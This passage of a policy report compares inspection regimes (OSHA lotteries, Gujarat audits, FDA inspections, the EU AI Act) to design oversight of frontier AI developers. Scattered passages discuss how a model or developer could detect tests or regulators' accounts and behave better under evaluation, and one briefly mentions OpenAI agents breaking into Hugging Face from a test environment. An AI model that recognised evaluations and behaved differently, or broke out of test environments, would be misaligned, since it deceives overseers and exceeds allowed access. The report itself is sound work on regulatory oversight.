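Levine and co-authors also used insurance claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise even as a workplace becomes safer. At very large factories, reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An AI regulator that judged its inspections by the number of incidents developers report could be misled in the same way, since a developer that started to log its agents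 properly would seem to get worse.

Levine compared the study to a clinical trial and called this kind of evidence the "gold standard". The Department of Labor's review, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, was more cautious and rated the evidence of cause and effect "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but were not selected, so they built their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit the selected firms. The reviewers accepted that the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand and that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

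The difference between California and Gujarat may be due to who benefits from compliance. By Levine's rough estimate, each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000, so fixing a dangerous machine that an inspector pointed out was often in the owner's interest anyway. In Gujarat, pollution control equipment cost a plant about $17,000 on average, and most of the benefit went to other people. California's program was also already partly targeted, because its lottery included only dangerous industries.

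AI developers would face both situations. A developer that learns of an accidental gap in its monitoring, like the one METR found at Anthropic, has its own reasons to close it. But a developer that skips a test to release a model three weeks earlier gains from the violation. Without a credible penalty, a visit may do as little to change its behavior as the extra visits did in Gujarat.

### Better targeting from a lottery

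The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, later ran a programme that combined targeting with random selection. Each year it asked between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries for their injury figures, then put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a priority list. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software picked some of them at random. Inspectors arrived unannounced and explained that the workplace had a relatively high injury rate.

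*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used these lotteries to estimate that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The paper then used machine learning to look for better ways of choosing workplaces. It found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those likely to have the most injuries. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same researchers estimated that better targeting could lead to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

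OSHA's rule relied on past injury rates, which are an imperfect guide to current danger because a workplace may have had one bad year or may already have fixed the problem. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether their method would have worked with only the information available at the time. In the online appendix, they report that models built with data from 2001 to 2006 produced similar gains when applied to the lists for 2007 to 2010.

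These gains depended on random inspections, because without a lottery the researchers could not have separated the effect of a visit from whatever had led officials to choose that workplace. The study used more than 16,000 entries on OSHA's lists, far more than a frontier AI regulator could collect. Such a regulator could still prioritize the firms where an inspection is likely to change the most, which may not be the ones with the worst records.

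The lottery mostly covered workplaces that had reported high injury rates. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules. Such targeting also misses firms that conceal injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

OSHA took some precautions against dishonest reporting. It randomly checked survey answers against employers' logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers. Each year it also added to its lists some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low rates. Johnson and colleagues say that earlier checks found little misreporting, but checking an employer's logs cannot reveal an injury that a worker never reported.

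### Tougher treatment for repeat violators

Under American air pollution law, a plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator", which exposes it to closer scrutiny and larger fines until it resolves the problem. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how burdensome plants found this treatment and how it affected their investment in cleaner equipment. In their simulations, ending the escalation while holding fines constant would raise the damage from pollution by 164%.

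This strongly supports the idea behind Harrington's model, that firms will comply partly to get off a regulator's strict list. The students in the laboratory responded only weakly to that incentive, but they were making quick decisions for small sums, whereas a plant may have years to decide on an investment. The 164%, like the Gujarat ratio of three to one, is a model's prediction for a policy that nobody tried.

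Escalation also requires the regulator to discover the first violation. A developer inspected only on suspicion could keep a clean record for years by avoiding suspicion, and would receive the light treatment meant for firms that comply.

### Gaming a known schedule

A predictable inspection schedule lets firms and governments behave well only when someone is measuring. Many American air quality monitors take a sample once every six days, on a schedule the federal government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellites to measure the air near these monitors on the other days as well. Particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on days the monitors were off, and the difference was concentrated in periods when a city risked breaching federal standards.

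Cities were also more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. They had reason to, since a breach can bring costly new restrictions on the whole area. The 1.6% gap includes pollution from many cars and homes whose owners did not know the monitoring schedule, so the sources that did respond presumably cut their emissions by much more.

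Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that could recognise an official emissions test, so the company did not need to know the date of a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used data such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

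The scheme came to light because researchers tested cars outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW. Both Volkswagens met the standard in a Californian government laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The group had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, and had not suspected Volkswagen of cheating.

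The road tests gave officials grounds for suspicion, but for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It recalled cars for a software update, but Californian regulators tested the update and found that it did not solve the problem. Repeated questions did not get the company to admit the deception. It did so in September 2015, after regulators threatened its sales by refusing to approve its next year's diesel models. Later that month the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, but did not say what the tests would be.

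Random test dates would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the software detected the test itself. Tests also have to be hard for the firm to distinguish from normal use. An AI developer could similarly make a released model more cautious when it receives well-known test questions or requests from a regulator's account. Officials could counter this by asking new questions through ordinary accounts. For a model used only inside the company, they would have to sample the usage logs instead.

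### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat's other experiment, which ran over the same period, tested a way to make private auditors report honestly. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The court had limited how many plants an audit team could take on and how long a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors caught filing false reports could lose their licences. But the plants still chose and paid the auditors.

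Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about $800, which suggested that audits were not being done properly. Some auditors were apparently not taking the measurements at all. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it did not trust them. Industry groups went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator was not following up.

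*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an audit reform at 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. At the rest, a lottery assigned the auditor, who received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks most closely earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

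Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the limit. Many of the false readings were only slightly below it, which was less likely to attract attention than an implausibly clean result. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the problem was mainly the incentives rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

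A 20% chance of a back-check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because an auditor files many reports. If each report has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies one will probably get away with it, but an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In the first year, nobody had announced a specific punishment for inaccuracy, but auditors could guess that they would lose future work if the checks went badly.

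Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. According to Duflo and colleagues, extra inspections alone did not reduce the share of readings more than ten times the limit, but the audit reform appears to have cut it from about 2.5% to under 1%, though this estimate is imprecise. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

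The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without central payment or back-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the results, and an auditor the plant could dismiss would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The reform also did not address the plants that filed no report, which made up roughly three in ten in both groups. According to the IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the regulator nevertheless found the results convincing enough to issue new rules in January 2015 with random assignment, non-negotiable fees and random checks.

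A government could organise audits of AI developers in much the same way, by collecting a levy from the companies and assigning auditors itself. Back-checks would be harder, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a developer may have retrained its model or deleted its logs by then. The developer would have to preserve the version the first auditor tested and the records that auditor relied on. Gujarat also had at least 34 audit firms to choose from in each year of the experiment. If only three or four organisations can competently examine a frontier model, random assignment will keep sending the same ones back, and they may hesitate to offend a developer whose cooperation they need for other work.

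### When discretion beats chance

Whether officials choose better than a lottery depends on how well their information predicts violations. Suppose that 10 of 100 firms each do 100 units of harm, the other 90 each do 5, and an inspection halves a firm's harm. A random visit prevents 7.25 units on average. If 30% of the firms that officials choose are among the ten most harmful, a visit prevents 16.75 units on average, more than twice as much.

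If the harmful firms learn to look like everyone else, officials will pick one only 10% of the time, no better than random selection. If these firms look cleaner than everyone else, officials may pick one only 3% of the time. Each visit then prevents about 3.9 units, little more than half of what random visits would prevent. That could happen with AI developers if the firms with the most to hide also had the best compliance staff and the tidiest reports.

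Discretion is also less valuable when firms do similar amounts of harm, because choosing carefully which ones to inspect then gains little over picking at random. It is most valuable when a few firms cause most of the damage, as in Gujarat. Harm from frontier AI may well be similarly concentrated, since a few developers have by far the most capable models. But a regulator can inspect all of those developers, so it needs discretion mainly to decide what to examine at each one.

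Officials must also want to find the worst violators. The model of Gujarat allows for plants paying bribes when inspectors come, but it assumes that the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as it can. An AI regulator might avoid inspecting a company that the government relies on for military work. Choosing companies by lottery protects against such motives, even when it is a poor way to find violations.

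Officials cannot tell from the inspections they select whether they are choosing well, because they rarely visit the firms they trust. In Gujarat, the evidence that officials chose well came from comparing their visits with random ones. A regulator that never inspected at random could not make this comparison, and might not notice if firms learned to hide the signs it relied on.

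## Medicine factories: routine surveillance and for-cause inspections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, both routinely and when it suspects a problem. Patients can rarely tell a badly made pill from a good one, and the manufacturer holds the test results and production records that would show the difference. An AI regulator similarly needs information that developers hold, but it has fewer sites to watch than the FDA, whose catalogue listed 5,953 at the end of September 2025.

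### What starts an inspection

The FDA carries out four main types of inspection:

| Type | What starts it | What it may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | A company applies to sell a new drug or to change how it makes one | Approval, or a refusal until the company fixes the problems |
| Surveillance | The plant's place in a risk ranking | No action, voluntary corrections or enforcement |
| For-cause | A complaint, a defect report or another reason to suspect poor quality | The same outcomes, usually over a specific concern |
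| Follow-up | A failed inspection or earlier enforcement | Acceptance of the corrections, or tougher enforcement |

The FDA says only about 20% of application reviews include an inspection. The agency may instead rely on a plant's good record with a similar product. When inspectors on a pre-approval visit find something that could affect drugs already on sale, they can widen the visit into a surveillance inspection.

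GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) explains the three grades the FDA gives after an inspection. "No action indicated" means inspectors found little or nothing wrong. "Voluntary action indicated" leaves the company to correct the problems itself. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for enforcement, such as a warning letter or an import alert, which lets officials stop a foreign plant's products at the border.

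Companies can read the FDA's procedures for most types of inspection in advance, but for-cause visits are an exception. According to slides from an FDA presentation, they are the "most unscripted" type, and the investigator may have an assignment that is not public.

The FDA receives far more signs of possible problems than it could follow up with visits. Manufacturers of approved drugs must report significant quality problems, in most cases within three working days, and patients and doctors can report defects too. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts about 16,600 such reports in fiscal 2025. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 355 for-cause inspections that year, for drug and medical device makers combined. Records that the FDA requests from a company can also give it grounds for an inspection. During the pandemic it reviewed some companies'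 records remotely and blocked imports because of what it found, and those import alerts later led to for-cause visits.

### From a fixed interval to a risk ranking

American law used to require the FDA to inspect each domestic drug plant every two years, but set no interval for foreign plants. The agency began ranking plants by risk in 2005. In 2012 Congress replaced the fixed interval with a "risk-based schedule" that covers both domestic and foreign plants.

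FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), a manual from the agency's drug centre, describes the ranking. Each site gets a score based on several kinds of information:

- what the site does and how dangerous a mistake would be, with attention to sterile products and drugs whose safe dose is close to a harmful one
- how many patients use its products
- its own inspection record, and the record of other plants in its country or region
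- recalls, defect reports and other signs of a hazard
- the time since its last surveillance inspection, and whether a trusted foreign regulator has visited

Officials then assign inspections to the sites with the highest scores, as far down the list as the number of investigators allows.

A site can rise in the ranking without doing anything wrong. Suppose, with invented weights, that a plant making sterile injections starts with 14 points because of its products and a recent recall, and a tablet plant with a clean record starts with 3. Each year since the last inspection adds 2 points. If the FDA visits the sterile plant every year, its score never exceeds 16. The tablet plant reaches 17 in the seventh year and passes the sterile plant.

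The FDA assigns an inspection to any site that has never had a surveillance visit, whatever its score. A plant without a record may look safe only because nobody has checked it. Citeline's *Warning Letters Mount As FDA Completes Initial Inspections Of Under-The-Radar Facilities* reported that when the agency worked through its uninspected sites before the pandemic, it found that they were more likely to have serious problems. A study of foreign inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy and described by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that the longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the less likely it was to comply. This is only a correlation, but it supports giving weight to the time since a plant's last inspection.

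Plants that have just failed an inspection or are on import alert come off the routine inspection list. Enforcement staff decide when to return to a failed plant, so these visits do not displace routine ones. An AI regulator could likewise keep separate budgets for the two kinds of inspection, so that a single scandal would not use up the year's routine inspections.

Guaranteed visits can also take time away from risk-based ones. The FDA postponed many inspections during the pandemic, which increased the number of sites it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years. Catching up left fewer investigators for the highest-risk sites. In fiscal 2024 the agency planned shorter inspections for some low-risk sites to free up time.

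The published procedure does not select any sites at random. The FDA improves the formula partly by comparing it with inspection results, so it risks the same distortion as a tax agency that trains a score on the cases the score selected. First visits to uninspected sites reduce that risk but reveal little about plants that passed once and then deteriorated.

The formula also depends on what companies report. They must tell the FDA each year how much of each drug they made, which helps the agency estimate how many patients a failure would affect. In October 2025 the FDA notified 9,571 registered establishments that their reports for the previous year were missing.

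### Comparing what the visits find

For-cause inspections find serious problems much more often than routine ones. *FDA Increased For-Cause Inspections Almost 250% in 2025* (2025), by Redica, a company that sells inspection data, reports that 33.5% of for-cause inspections ended in "official action indicated". That is 5.6 times the rate for routine inspections, which implies a routine rate of about 6%. But Redica counts follow-ups to failed inspections and warning letters as for-cause, so part of the gap comes from plants that the FDA already knew had problems.

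Even with a cleaner definition, for-cause visits should find more problems because they begin with evidence that something is wrong. This is a selection effect. A doctor who tests only people with symptoms will diagnose a larger share of patients than one who screens the whole town, but that doesn't show which doctor saves more lives.

In fiscal 2021, during the pandemic, the FDA postponed most routine work and made more for-cause inspections than surveillance inspections. According to GAO, 30% of that year's inspections ended in the most serious grade, compared with 13% in fiscal 2019. But the agency made only 365 inspections, down from 1,671, so those rates imply about 110 serious findings in 2021 and about 217 in 2019. Judging the FDA by the share of inspections with serious findings would therefore be misleading, because that share more than doubled while the number of dangerous plants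 it found fell by about half. The comparison is imperfect because most of the 2021 inspections were in the United States, whereas most of those in 2019 were abroad.

How much a visit protects patients also depends on how long the problem would have lasted without it. Suppose complaints about a drug would have led the company to fix the fault within 3 months anyway, while an unnoticed fault would continue for 24. A for-cause visit with a 33.5% hit rate then prevents one month of faulty production on average, and a routine visit with a 6% hit rate prevents about 1.4 months. If the company would have ignored the complaints for 24 months too, the for-cause visit prevents 8 months at the same hit rate and is easily the better choice.

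When regulators wait for a complaint before inspecting, people can be harmed first. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, which caused vision loss and deaths. The outbreak prompted an inspection, which found that the manufacturer had not followed procedures to prevent contamination.

An average hit rate is a poor guide to the value of the next visit. Suppose visits prompted by the 100 strongest complaints find serious problems 50% of the time, those prompted by the next 100 find them 4% of the time, and routine visits find them 6% of the time. Complaint-driven visits average 27%, but once an agency has dealt with the strong complaints, another routine visit is more likely to find a serious problem than a visit prompted by a weak complaint.

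Results also depend on who inspects. In 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that 16 FDA inspectors had found problems in all of the more than 325 inspections they made in India. Lawmakers described "tremendous variation" in inspection outcomes in India and China. If an agency sends its toughest inspectors to investigate complaints, they will account for some of the difference in hit rates between for-cause and routine inspections. An AI regulator with a handful of inspectors would struggle to tell how much of the difference was due to them.

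A hit rate measures what inspectors write down rather than what inspections achieve, so a better comparison would follow what happens to patients after each kind of visit. Research described by Gies College of Business (2025) goes part of the way by linking poor inspection results to fewer drug shortages later. Wang, one of the researchers, suggests that plants improve their processes after an inspection exposes weaknesses.

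### How much notice to give

In 2019 GAO found that the FDA almost never announced inspections in the United States but gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. Foreign manufacturers could use that time to fix problems or hide them. FDA staff based in China and India made some unannounced visits, but they carried out only 27% of the inspections in China and 10% of those in India.

The FDA had already seen what plants could hide when they had notice. In late 2013 Altaf Lal, the head of its India office, won approval for a pilot that would make every inspection there unannounced or at short notice. An extract from Katherine Eban's book on the generic drug industry, quoted by Chemjobber (2019), describes one of the first visits. Inspectors had planned to arrive at a plant on a Monday in January 2014, but suspected that the managers had heard about it and went on the Sunday instead. They expected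 a quiet laboratory but found workers backdating documents. Plans for a surprise inspection can leak, which is a reason to let inspectors change the date themselves.

A dramatic case does not show how much notice matters on average, so GAO recommended that the FDA design its next pilot in a way that would let it evaluate the results. That pilot began in March 2022 and aimed for about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections in India and China. Unannounced inspections gave at most 72 hours' notice, and sometimes less than an hour, while announced inspections gave at least eight weeks.

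By May 2024 the agency had begun 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. An internal review of the first phase in India found that unannounced inspections were practical. Inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there, which caused no difficulty. They could not complete two other inspections, one because the company had gone out of business and the other because a plant on import alert said it was not ready. In both of those cases they went to a different plant the next day.

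Unannounced inspections also required more staff. The FDA had usually sent one investigator abroad, but for safety it sent two on the pilot's unannounced visits, so 250 such visits would take as many people as 500 ordinary inspections. The agency had few investigators to spare. From October 2021 to June 2024, it hired 105 investigators into its general pool of about 230 positions and lost the same number, partly because of frequent travel. In June 2024, seven of the nine investigator posts in its China office were vacant.

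In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing. On 6 May, without waiting for the final results, it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. Eglovitch and Mezher (2025) linked the decision to a presidential order in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*. The commissioner said that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The FDA also planned to clarify that its investigators should refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. It warned that it could act against any firm that delayed or refused an unannounced drug inspection.

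The practice then changed quickly. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, give figures for the agency's foreign offices:

| Office | Unannounced in fiscal 2025 | Unannounced in fiscal 2026, part-year |
|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139 inspections | 87% of 76 inspections |
| China | 19% of 192 inspections | 61% of 114 inspections |

This may well be the right policy, but it makes the effect of surprise harder to measure. With 87% unannounced, only about ten of the Indian inspections in 2026 were announced, too few for a useful comparison.

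National averages cannot replace the trial. When the FDA announced the expansion, it said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance warning. But in its fiscal 2025 figures for drug plants, 21.6% of inspections in the United States received the most serious grade, compared with 8.0% in China. The discrepancy may arise because the first claim also covers food and other products. The averages also cannot establish whether Chinese plants are cleaner or just had time to prepare.

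The FDA still announces certain domestic inspections so that the right records and staff will be available. A surprise visit to an AI developer could waste a day if the engineer who understands a monitoring system is on holiday. If the regulator ordered the company to preserve its logs when it gave notice, it could safely allow a few days to assemble the right staff.

FDA inspectors abroad have also generally relied on interpreters provided by the plant. The agency designed a separate pilot in China to test independent interpreters but had postponed it by May 2024. AI inspectors would have a similar problem if they needed a developer's own engineers to explain its logs.

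### The Ranbaxy case

For years Ranbaxy, then India's largest maker of generic drugs, sold medicines in the United States that did not meet American standards. The medicines came from two Indian plants, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas, and included an antibiotic and drugs for severe acne, epilepsy and nerve pain. Routine oversight did not stop them from reaching patients, partly because inspectors judge a plant largely by its records, and Ranbaxy had given the government false information.

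Dinesh Thakur, Ranbaxy's director of research information and project management, worked close to the data that regulators relied on. He contacted the FDA in 2005, after leaving the company. According to Stein Mitchell (2013), the law firm that represented him, he alleged that Ranbaxy had falsified drug data and systematically broken manufacturing and laboratory rules. Thakur could tell officials which records to doubt, while an inspector who saw only a neat set of results could not have known they were made up.

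Enforcement was slow even with an informed insider. In 2007 Thakur sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from the two plants in September 2008, three years after he first contacted the agency. In 2012 the company accepted a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to correct its practices.

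On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and deliberately making false statements to the government (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*). The investigation had taken eight years (People Matters, *Ranbaxy settles US suits, to pay fines of $500 million*). Ranbaxy agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS-OIG, 2013, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*). Thakur was entitled to $48.6 million. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that nobody knew whether the faulty drugs had harmed patients.

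The Ranbaxy case supports suspicion-triggered inspection, since a senior employee exposed what routine visits had missed. But this depended on the employee both understanding the deception and being willing to report it, and a regulator cannot count on having such a person at every company. Routine inspections of foreign plants were also weak at the time because the plants usually had weeks to prepare, so the case is poor evidence about what frequent, unannounced visits would have found.

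The FDA now acts faster once it has inspected a plant. In fiscal 2024 it completed 88% of regulatory actions against failing plants within six months of the end of the inspection, up from 63% in 2020, according to an FDA summary. These figures don't include the time between a tip and the inspection. An AI regulator should probably track both delays, since a developer may have replaced the model in question long before a Ranbaxy-style investigation finished.

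### What an AI regulator has and lacks

A failed routine inspection can delay a company's next product, because companies need FDA approval to sell most new prescription drugs. That delay may cost the company far more than a capped fine. Of nearly 10,000 applications from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required a factory assessment, the FDA withheld approval from about 12% because of problems at the factory. More than half of those refusals involved factories that already had a serious or potentially serious inspection result.

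AI regulators mostly lack this power. Neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to get comparable approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Under the US government's informal reviews of unreleased models, a failed inspection has no fixed consequence.

Requiring approval only before sale would also miss dangers that arise during testing. A medicine generally endangers patients only after it leaves the factory, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. A licensing system for AI would have to cover some internal uses, or the most dangerous period might be over before the regulator could act.

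Independent testing is the closest match for AI. The FDA can have products analysed without relying on the manufacturer's figures. In one study, laboratories tested 189 aerosol products, such as sunscreens and antiperspirants, for the carcinogen benzene and found average levels well below the recommended limit. In another, the agency checked more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products for two toxic solvents that had killed children in other countries, and found none above the safety limit. An AI regulator can test released models in the same way, but not unreleased ones. Unlike a pill, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

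Medicine inspectors also have detailed manufacturing rules to check factories against. The violations that most often lead the FDA to withhold approval include failing to investigate faulty batches thoroughly, having a quality control unit whose procedures are unwritten or ignored, and controlling microbial contamination poorly. Inspectors can establish each of these from records and observation, without proving that a particular patient was harmed.

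The first two have counterparts at an AI developer. An inspector could ask whether staff investigated every alarm from the monitoring system, and whether the safety team followed a written procedure when it approved a model for internal use. But many of a developer's promises are in a safety framework that it wrote and can revise. An inspector who finds that the company followed a weak framework has no violation to report unless the law sets a minimum standard.

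Regulators in different countries could share routine inspections of AI developers. In fiscal 2025 the FDA accepted 392 surveillance inspections by European and British regulators in place of its own, but only one for-cause inspection, presumably because an agency with a specific concern wants to send its own inspectors. Most frontier developers operate in several countries, and shared routine inspections would spare them repeated visits if each government trusted the others' inspectors and could still send its own when it suspected a violation.

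## Inspection and audit powers in current AI laws

The EU's AI Act lets officials decide when to demand a developer's documents and when to examine its models directly, including the source code. American states mostly rely on developers to publish and report information about themselves, although Illinois will also require annual audits by private third parties from 2028.

The EU AI Act requires all companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document how their models work. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents as examples. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission has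 been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

### Requests for documents

The Commission will usually begin with a request for information. *Article 91* (European Commission online edition of the Act) lets it ask for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It doesn't have to suspect a violation, so it could send the same questions to every provider every year as a routine document check.

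Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the provider trained it. But the provider or its lawyers write the answers, and the threat of a fine deters false answers only if someone is likely to detect them.

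### When officials may evaluate a model

Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a body of representatives from EU countries. It may do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel".

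The condition on compliance checks could favour dishonest providers. Vague answers give the AI Office a reason to evaluate a provider's model, but false answers that are complete and tidy may not, because nothing seems to be missing. Ranbaxy benefited in the same way when it gave medicine inspectors invented records. The Commission could argue that information it cannot verify is insufficient, which seems a reasonable reading, but a provider could contest it in court.

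The panel that issues qualified alerts has up to 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90* (European Commission edition), it may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons.

The AI Office can investigate systemic risk without an alert from the scientific panel. Article 92 allows these evaluations "in particular" after an alert, so officials could also act on an incident, a news report or their own tests of a released model. The "reason to suspect" test applies to the panel's alerts, and Article 92 sets no equivalent threshold for the AI Office. The office must state its purpose and reasons when it requests access to a model.

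An alert also doesn't oblige the AI Office to act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel to approve an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter.

The panel has little access of its own to inside information. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse. Only the expert leading the task and the contributors can read any documents that arrive, so most members voting on an alert might have to rely on a few colleagues' account of the evidence. The majority rule protects companies from one mistaken or hostile expert, and officials can still act on their own when a danger is too urgent for a vote.

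Article 92 may even permit routine evaluations. The AI Office could arguably evaluate one new frontier model every quarter, or pick systemic-risk models at random, if it consulted the Board and explained its selection plan. A provider might object that random selection is not a valid reason for an evaluation and that EU law forbids disproportionate measures. The competition cases described earlier concern surprise searches of company premises, so they would probably help the provider less than they seem to.

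### Access to weights, code and infrastructure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what evaluators may ask for. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date it entered into force. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access may include:

- queries through a programming interface, and internal access
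- the model's source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model

The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. Evaluators with the weights could try to remove a model's trained refusals and see what it can do without them. If they also had access to the hosting infrastructure, they could check that the model answering their questions is the one the company claims. Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access was decisive against this kind of substitution.

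The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. Speed could determine whether a test is practical. A test of 100,000 questions takes more than 11 days if the provider allows one question every ten seconds, but less than three hours at ten questions a second.

These powers go far beyond those given to the private investigators of the Hugging Face breach, who could not even query the main model involved. The Commission must still tailor its request to the evaluation's objectives, so checking whether a company's documentation is complete would hardly justify demanding the model's weights.

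Officials can also order a provider to disable logging that would track or record their access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the test questions, train the model to answer them well, or teach it to recognise officials. Volkswagen's emissions software shows how much a firm can gain from detecting a test. But if someone stole the weights during the evaluation, or the company disputed the results, the disabled logs might have shown what happened. The Commission would therefore need to keep its own record, which the provider could not read.

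The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider their ownership, management and staff links to providers, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. This may be unavoidable when few organisations can examine a frontier model and many of them already work with developers. The provider can object that an expert isn't independent, but it doesn't choose the expert, so it can't reward leniency by hiring the same one again, as the plants in Gujarat could.

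### No surprise visits, and little reach over unreleased models

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the 2026 regulation expressly lets officials enter a general-purpose model provider's premises. A lawyer might argue that access to hosting infrastructure includes a visit to a data centre, but the Commission would still have to send a request with its reasons and a deadline, so the provider would know that the evaluators were coming.

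The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, grants a stronger power. It lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest platforms and ask staff for explanations on the spot. The AI Act's rules on finished products, such as chatbots, also draw on a 2019 product safety regulation that provides for unannounced inspections. The AI Office supervises some products whose maker also built the underlying model, so it may be able to inspect those companies unannounced. But this power covers the product, and a company could challenge its use to investigate the model.

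The difference matters most for conduct that testing a model will not reveal, such as a skipped safety review. The Commission can request the relevant records, but the company selects and sends them. Officials have no express power under these articles to read the originals on site or interview the engineers who wrote them.

Models that a company never sells are even harder to inspect under the Act. Its definition of a provider, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*, covers a body that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. A company that only uses its model internally may not meet that definition. The Act's preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exclusion applies to a model that helps to build the company's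 commercial models.

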